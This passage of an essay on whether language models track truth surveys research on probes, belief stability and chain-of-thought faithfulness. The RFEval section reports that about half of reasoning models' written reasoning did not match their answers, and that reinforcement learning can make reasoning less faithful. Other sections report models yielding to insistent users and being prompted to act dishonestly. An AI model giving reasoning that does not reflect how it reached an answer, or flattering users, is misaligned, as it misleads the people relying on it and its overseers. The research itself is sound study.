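When compact proofs work, they support claims about untried questions without relying on sampling. The 500 correct answers at the start gave a lower bound of 99.4% on accuracy with 95% confidence, while the 200 column checks give certainty. But the proof derives the accuracy from the procedure, so a defender of the summary view can accept it.

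### Do good predictors contain the structure of their domain?

The right procedure for a sum is known in advance, but in science, people hope that a network trained to predict will discover the structure behind its data. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law that explains them.

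Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples of a new task, the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used these quantities should have needed little help. Its predictions of the force were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led them to Newton's law every time.

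This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the network. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so the network could learn little about the masses from the positions. But the distance to the sun can be worked out from the positions, and three of the five formulas left it out.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a short line and moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled sequences, and ask it to label others. They repeat this many times with new labels. If the network organises what it learns by position, it should

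- give the same label to sequences that end at the same position, and
- often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions.

Each measure runs from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). With five positions, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the moves it predicted were always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

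The results for the board game Othello were worse. All the networks predicted legal moves about 90% of the time. On the first measure, a transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.703, and one with no previous training scored 0.708. On the second, the trained transformer scored 0.624, worse than the untrained one's 0.843. Other types of network improved on the first measure after training on games but also did worse on the second.

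These results can be reconciled with the Othello study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, in which a network kept an internal record of the board. A network can use such a record to choose moves without using it to learn something else. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The networks had learned about as much of the board as their original task required.

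In the orbit test, the network made successful predictions for solar systems it had never seen, so its accuracy did not come from memorised answers, but there was no sign that it contained Newton's law. It may have contained something closer to Kepler's ellipses, which the test did not cover. Predictive success is therefore evidence that a network matches some regularity in its data, but much weaker evidence that it matches the deeper law. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

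### Can a track record be enough?

Most users will never know how a network gets its answers. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists can be justified in believing that such a network is reliable, but not just because it has been right so far.

He argues that the record of deep learning in general is no help, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. The record of a particular network is better evidence, but he sees two problems with it. Developers can often train many networks that do equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that even a large test will miss most of them.

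The carrying machine and the partial-table machine illustrate the first problem, since their records on the 8,000 stored pairs are identical. The second problem is less serious when estimating average accuracy than when estimating accuracy on a particular kind of case. Suppose there are 1,000 rare diseases, each of which affects one patient in 10,000. Together they affect 10% of patients. A random test of 1,000 patients will include about 100 with a rare disease but will miss about 905 of the 1,000 diseases, so the tester will know almost nothing about the network's accuracy on most of them. But the 100 patients are still a fair sample of the rare cases, so her estimate of overall accuracy is sound as long as the same sort of patients keep coming. Duede's argument therefore depends on future cases being like the tested ones, which a track record can't guarantee.

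People have long relied on things they didn't understand, but doing so may be riskier with a network than with a drug. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. However, human bodies change slowly, and doctors had some idea of which differences between patients might matter. A network may make errors just because an image comes from a different scanner or has a different amount of space above the shoulders.

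Scientists usually have more reason to trust their instruments than a track record. They trust a mercury thermometer because they know that mercury expands with heat, and a computer simulation because they know the theory behind it. Duede argues that we can't justify trust in deep learning in either of these ways, or in the way we justify trust in human experts. But for Nanda's small network, we now have a justification close to the one for a simulation, since we know the procedure it uses and why that procedure gives the right answer. We are still far from knowing this about the hospital's diagnostic program.

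### When a model shows its working

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A user who can't inspect the weights can check this reasoning instead, but it shows how the model reached its answer only if the answer depends on it.

Someone could add a second table to the full-table machine, with an explanation for each sum. For 27 + 58, the machine prints "7 and 8 make 15, carry the ten" and then the answer, 85. The explanation is correct, but the answer comes from the first table and would be the same even if the explanation were nonsense.

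Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested for this in 12 openly available reasoning models, using 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code, law and medical research. They first let a model solve a problem normally. They then ran it again with a flawed piece of reasoning inserted at the start of its own, written to lead to a particular wrong answer, and recorded what the model did next. They counted the reasoning as faithful if

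1. the reasoning and the answer agreed in both runs, or the model explained why it had changed its mind, and
2. the inserted reasoning changed the model's later reasoning or its answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Failures were most common in mathematics and code, and larger models were not reliably better.

The second condition is open to criticism because a careful mathematician would also fail it. If a model's output identifies the planted mistake and returns to the original answer, it counts as unfaithful because the answer hasn't changed. However, most of the failures came from the first condition, usually because a model's reasoning supported one answer and it then gave another without explanation.

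Han and colleagues also tested whether accuracy could serve as a proxy for faithfulness. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, they found only a weak link between the two, which was not statistically significant. A model's correct answers are therefore little evidence that its written reasoning produced them.

Training may be part of the reason a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Within families of related models, adding reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards sometimes made the reasoning less faithful even when accuracy did not drop. These rewards usually depend on the final answer, so a model can receive them whether or not its written steps led to that answer.

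## Whether language models track truth in general

Knowing how a language model adds numbers does not show us how it gets capitals or drug doses right. It might have a separate mechanism for each subject. It might also have one that serves every subject, such as an internal mark that separates statements it treats as true from the rest and influences whatever it outputs. The model's correct answers would then share a much broader basis than Budding's common factor for the Eiffel Tower. Such a mark would also be a good candidate for the property that the robust-property view needs.

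### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what such a mark would have to be like for us to call it a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work. An economist can offer a person a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows, and see which bet she takes, but a language model can't receive the money. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

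- **Accuracy:** it classifies most statements correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a statement makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way for cities, numbers and medicine.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to work out what to output.

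Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But researchers can check it only on statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A representation of either property would score as highly as a representation of truth. Truth and these properties would differ on disputed questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, but researchers have no settled answers to check those against.

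In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. They judged it by accuracy alone, and it did well. Their data included statements like "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Training the classifier on some other negated statements did not fix this.

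Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 100%. However, coherence alone is too weak to show that a model tracks truth, because the statements that are true in a novel also fit together. A method that Collin Burns and colleagues based on coherence in 2022 also had trouble with negation.

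Uniformity, the requirement that a model mark truth the same way across subjects, is most relevant to whether the model has one truth-tracking property or many. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. A model with a different mark for each subject would still track truth piecemeal, but researchers could not use the mark for cities to tell which medical claims the model classifies as true.

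### How a truth probe works

To look for a mark of this kind, researchers train a probe. They collect true and false statements, run each one through the model, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word. The activations form a list of numbers, x. A program then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

Pr(true) = σ(w · x + b)

high for the true statements and low for the false ones, where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction. This is what researchers mean by a "truth direction". The probe never receives the statement itself, so it can use only information that the activations contain.

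The researchers must then test the probe on new statements. Llama 3.3 70B, a common choice for these experiments, has 8,192 numbers in each list. With only 1,200 training statements, some set of weights will almost certainly separate those labeled "true" from those labeled "false" perfectly, even if the labels were random.

A common measure of a probe is the AUROC, which researchers also applied to the breast cancer network. Here it is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

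Several studies from 2022 to 2024 reported probes that worked well on statements outside their training data, and some concluded that language models have a general truth direction. But the evidence was already mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2023 for a consistent "geometry of truth", yet they found that the direction for affirmative statements about cities sometimes differed from the direction for negated ones. Later experiments have tested the claim of a general truth direction more severely.

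### Negation and unfamiliar wording

How well a probe handles negation depends partly on its layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple positive statements at each layer of a model and tested them on negated ones. Probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on positive statements, but those in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements. Probes in the middle layers did well on both.

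A possible explanation is that the early layers register only whether the names in a statement belong together. "Paris" and "France" do, so an early probe would give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". On positive statements, belonging together coincides with truth, so accuracy alone is a poor criterion for whether a probe tracks truth.

If a probe fails on new statements, the problem may be the probe rather than the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, therefore trained new probes on each altered version of their statements. If even these probes did badly, the true and false statements must have become harder to separate in the model's activations. The team added typing errors and stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them into the word order of the film character Yoda, and translated them into French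 and Spanish. They tested ten openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

To compare such different changes, they measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each successive token of the statement. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if every token had a probability of 1/1,000, it is 1,000. For one family of models whose training text is public, perplexity closely matched how rarely the wording occurred in that text.

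Probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The AUROC fell steadily as perplexity rose, and a decline also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the decline was about four times as steep as on simple statements. It persisted even among questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary test, and larger models were no more robust. Knowledge of history was more fragile than knowledge of marketing or sociology, and the amount of training text on each topic did not explain the difference.

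Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. Some of the decline may have other causes. Typing errors can remove information that a reader would also need, or turn 1914 into 1941, and the automatic translations may contain mistakes. Even so, a model does poorly on coherence if its mark for truth weakens when someone rearranges a sentence, because rewording should make no difference.

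### Different kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) kept the wording simple and varied the kind of truth. They used statements that are true by definition, by observation (water boils at 100°C), by logic, within a work of fiction (Frodo carries the Ring), or as ordinary moral judgments. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, so the model apparently represents them in similar ways.

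The probes failed on two further sets. For the first, the model answered science questions normally, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. The set consists of cases where the model switched to the user's choice. For the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the user's request. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these sets, little better than guessing. A probe trained on the dishonest-person set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, worse than guessing.

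But a single probe trained on all the sets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that general and local truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of the two. To see how this could happen, suppose one internal number, g, is always 1 for truths and −1 for falsehoods. Another, f, is 3 for truths and −3 for falsehoods in geography, but is randomly 3 or −3 when a user is pressing for an answer. A probe trained on geography that learns to add g and f is always right about geography. When a user is pressing for an answer, f outweighs g and the probe is right half the time. A probe trained on both sets can learn to ignore f, and is then always right.

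A probe's success on all the sets together does not prove that the model contains anything like g. The probe could be adding up several signals, each of which varies with truth on one subject and stays constant on the others. The sum would separate true from false on every subject in the training data. The team did find several independent directions that each worked across all the sets, which is harder to explain this way. Success on a subject left out of training would still be better evidence than success on one included in it.

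The labels for the insistent user record whether the model abandoned its first answer, which may have been wrong. Even a probe that identified truth perfectly could therefore fail to detect this kind of dishonesty.

The team also found a quantity that predicts how well a probe will transfer. For two probes with weights a and b, it is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ describes how the activations vary and covary across the test statements. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of sets, while the ordinary angle between the two directions accounted for only 56%. The result is less surprising than it looks, because this quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe is nearly perfect on those statements, another that largely agrees with it will do well too.

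The relation between these directions depends partly on training. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the insistent-user set in the version of Llama 70B trained only to predict text, but 0.62 in the version trained further as a chatbot. Training that changes how a model talks to people can therefore also change how unified its representation of truth is.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

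A probe might find information in a model that plays no part in producing the output, just as a mechanic can tell an engine's speed from its noise even though muffling the noise wouldn't slow the engine. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require both that the information be accurate and that the model use it.

To test whether a model uses a representation of truth, researchers change its activations and observe how its output changes. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researchers shift the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Such tests are harder for truth than for grammar. If researchers change a noun from plural to singular inside the model, they know that "is" should become more likely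 than "are". But a change in a belief can affect behaviour in many ways, depending on what else the model is doing, because true beliefs are useful for lying as well as for speaking honestly.

Ying and colleagues ran a test of this kind by adding truth directions to a model's activations while it answered questions. Subject-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly worsened its performance. So the general direction, which best meets the criterion of uniformity, may fail the criterion of use. The subject-specific directions meet the criterion of use but are not uniform. The model may still use a general mark of truth that these methods missed or disturbed in the wrong way, but on present evidence, the mechanisms that help produce correct answers appear to be subject-specific.

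### Whether an answer fits its neighbours

A model's behaviour can also show how much its correct answers depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-30B each question 30 times and kept the 995 questions that it got right every time. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

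If a model answers a prompt correctly thirty times out of thirty, the 95% lower bound on its probability of answering correctly is 0.05^(1/30), or about 90%. This bound applies only to the exact prompt that the researchers repeated, so the fall in accuracy on other prompts does not contradict it.

They then looked for a way to predict which answers would survive. One of their questions asks for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, who was Marcelo Viana. A model that knows about his career should be harder to talk out of the answer than one that has stored only this fact. For each of 2,000 facts, they wrote about eight related questions and calculated

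neighbour consistency = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same for the m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right, gets two of four neighbours right every time and the other two half the time, the score is 0.25^(1/4), or about 0.71. As written, the formula gives 0 if the model never gets one of the neighbours right, however well it does on the rest.

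The main experiment tested four models under two kinds of pressure. In the first, other "speakers" in the conversation endorsed a wrong answer or talked at length about the wrong person. In the second, the prompt attributed misleading material to sources of varying respectability. The table shows results for the first kind, on questions the model had always answered correctly. It compares the 35% of these questions with the highest neighbour consistency to the 35% with the lowest.

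| Model | Drop in accuracy, high consistency | Drop in accuracy, low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2 | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The drops are smaller than in the first experiment because these tests added only one piece of misleading material. When more speakers were added and all gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 81% for high consistency and 62% for low. A single speaker who gave the right answer helped both groups considerably. Asking the models to reconsider their answers usually helped too, but letting them reason in writing first sometimes made the results worse.

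These results are hard to reconcile with the strict summary view. The questions in both groups have the same record of correct answers, but a model responds to the two groups differently in new situations. The results do not show that a model has one general property, because the difference is between facts within the same model. Changing an answer when others disagree is also not always a fault, since a person who hears several others agree on a different answer has some reason to doubt her own.

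Xu and colleagues also used different methods to teach a model 100 facts it had got wrong. Training on reworded questions raised its accuracy on those facts to 92.4%, and further training to give the same answer whatever text came before the question raised it to 93.0%. Under pressure, the first version averaged 30.9% and the second 60.6%. The second version had practised ignoring surrounding text, which is much of what the pressure tests required, but an ordinary test of the 100 facts would have shown almost no difference between the two.

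### Whether a belief survives other beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure something similar from the inside. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its support for the claim about Norway is then more fragile. Their measure of the stability of a belief P is

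stability = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x considered)

x is any other statement in the same subject that the model doesn't reject, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 88 out of 100 such statements, the stability of P is 0.88.

The researchers estimate the probabilities with a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. The statements in the last class are about made-up subjects, such as a city called Norminsk. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and apply a probe to its activations. They set t at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe counts as beliefs. This value can be only slightly above a third.

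Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A second estimation method gave scores much closer to 1 but ranked the beliefs similarly. A belief's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models, which could be due to the statements themselves or to a quirk shared by the measurements.

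To see whether stability affects behaviour, the team paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model three times about each. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its first answer moved more, on average, when the belief was less stable. A result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 29,000 tries if the combinations were independent coin tosses, but they are not independent, because the models come from four families and faced the same statements. The effects were also small, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero on their own.

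Dies and colleagues warn against treating stability as reliability. A model that can't be moved from a false answer has a very stable belief. Their measure also counts a rise in confidence after a challenge as instability, just as it does a fall.

### When a question is about someone's belief

A language model's answer can depend on whether a claim is true even when the question is about something else. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Across 500 true and 500 false claims, the models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true.

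This gap depended on the verb. It was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and about −14 with "I seriously doubt", meaning the models did better in the second case when the claim was false. The five largest models were much less willing to confirm a false belief at 100% stated confidence than at 80%.

When the verb changes, the models' errors often come from checking the facts, not from losing track of them. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of the responses mainly checked whether X was true. On false claims, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think", and telling them to check lowered it to 37%. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the models were often trying a different task, and their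 habit of checking facts would make them right if the user had asked whether X was true.

### Profiles instead of a single property

If no single mark for truth explains a model's correct answers, something else must explain why the model does well on some subjects and badly on others. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) looks for the explanation in the connections between a system and the facts, which he calls routes. They include perception, measurement, records, other people's reports, checks for consistency, and feedback from actions that succeed or fail.

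Reynolds studies "arrangements", each consisting of a language model and any prompts, search tools, sensors, checking programs and human reviewers active for a particular task. An arrangement's profile records which routes affect the output and which of them can correct the others. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" to mean only that such routes support correct outputs in a pattern. Nozick's conditions, by contrast, concern whether someone knows a particular fact.

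A laboratory can report that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead using a calibrated instrument, and if the sample or the instrument changes, later checks can expose a mistake. A language model without any such connection to the sample can output the same sentence because numbers like 3.2 are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but a different amount of lead would have led to a different sentence only in the laboratory.

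People observed, measured, argued and corrected one another before they wrote the text used to train language models, and the results of those corrections survive in the models. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. This answerability depends on what the writers were correcting for. A model trained on propaganda also retains the effects of corrections, but those corrections made the text more persuasive or more loyal to a party rather than more accurate.

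What a language model lacks on its own is a live route. Once training is over, a new fact can't change what it outputs, as when Venezuela moves its capital after the training data ends. Reynolds says an arrangement has corrective control over some matter only if five things are true of it:

- Changes in the facts can reach it.
- It can register a mismatch between its output and the facts.
- The check does not simply repeat the error that it is meant to catch.
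- The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs fixing.
- A detected mismatch can lead to a better output in time.

A thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the thermometer drifts satisfies the first four. If everyone ignores the monitor, the arrangement still lacks corrective control.

Training with automatic checks, such as tests of computer code, can satisfy all five while the training lasts. The finished model keeps the benefit but no longer has the checks. Reynolds offers an alternative to Pritchard's charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth. He says a chatbot invents a reference because nothing connects its output to a library catalogue, and that the remedy is to add a connection. He expects text-only models to be better at general patterns than at exact quotations, authors' names and reference numbers, because training preserves the style of a record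 more reliably than its details.

### Testing the profile

The proposal makes predictions about where each addition to a model should help:

| Addition | Where outputs should improve | What should remain weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from people | Conversation, and facts that the raters can check | Facts that the raters can't check |
| Search | Recent and well-documented facts | Measurement and experiment |
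| Calculators and running code | Tasks for which the model calls the right tool | Cases with outdated data or inadequate tests |
| Images and sensors | Recognising what is present | Calibrated measurement |
| Practical feedback and expert review | Subjects with quick, competent feedback | Subjects with little or delayed feedback |

Reynolds suggests an experiment in medicine that compares questions about what the guidelines recommend with questions that require a fresh measurement from the patient. Suppose a model answers 70% of the first kind correctly and 50% of the second. Reynolds would expect search to help mainly with the first kind, for example by raising the scores to 88% and 52%. If search alone raised both scores by 18 points, that would count against his view.

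A simpler theory, which considers only what information is available, makes the same prediction, because search supplies the information needed for guideline questions and a measurement supplies what the others need. Reynolds accepts this. The extra detail in his proposal is justified only if it predicts how new combinations of tools and tasks will perform better than the simpler theory does. For example, his proposal predicts that a second model will be a more useful checker if it makes different mistakes from the first, even when both have the same information and are equally accurate. He describes how to run such comparisons but reports no results from real systems, so the proposal's main empirical claim is still untested.

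Reynolds's profile already has one advantage over a model's accuracy profile, because it consists of causes, which researchers must identify before they see the scores. Defenders of the summary view could dismiss an accuracy profile as a more detailed summary. Suppose two medical systems have given identical answers all year, one from its weights and the other by looking up the current guidelines. If a guideline changes tonight, only the second can give the new answer tomorrow. The strict summary view can't account for this difference.

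The looser summary view can accept Reynolds's whole account. He says that deflationists may be right about truth, since his subject is the practices that lead people and systems to get things right. His proposal therefore supports the claim that correct outputs have causes that extend to untried cases, but it gives no reason to count accuracy among them.

The adding machines show another limit of judging a system by its connections with the world. The carrying machine and the full-table machine have no live routes, and each gives correct sums because its maker knew arithmetic. Their profiles are therefore much the same, but only the carrying machine can add 345 and 278. Reynolds treats mathematics as a contrasting case, because a proof can correct an error without any new observation. But the same difficulty arises with factual questions. Two networks trained on the same text, with the same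 search tool, may differ in whether a rewording or a misleading remark changes their answers. To explain that difference, a profile would also have to include the mechanisms inside the network.
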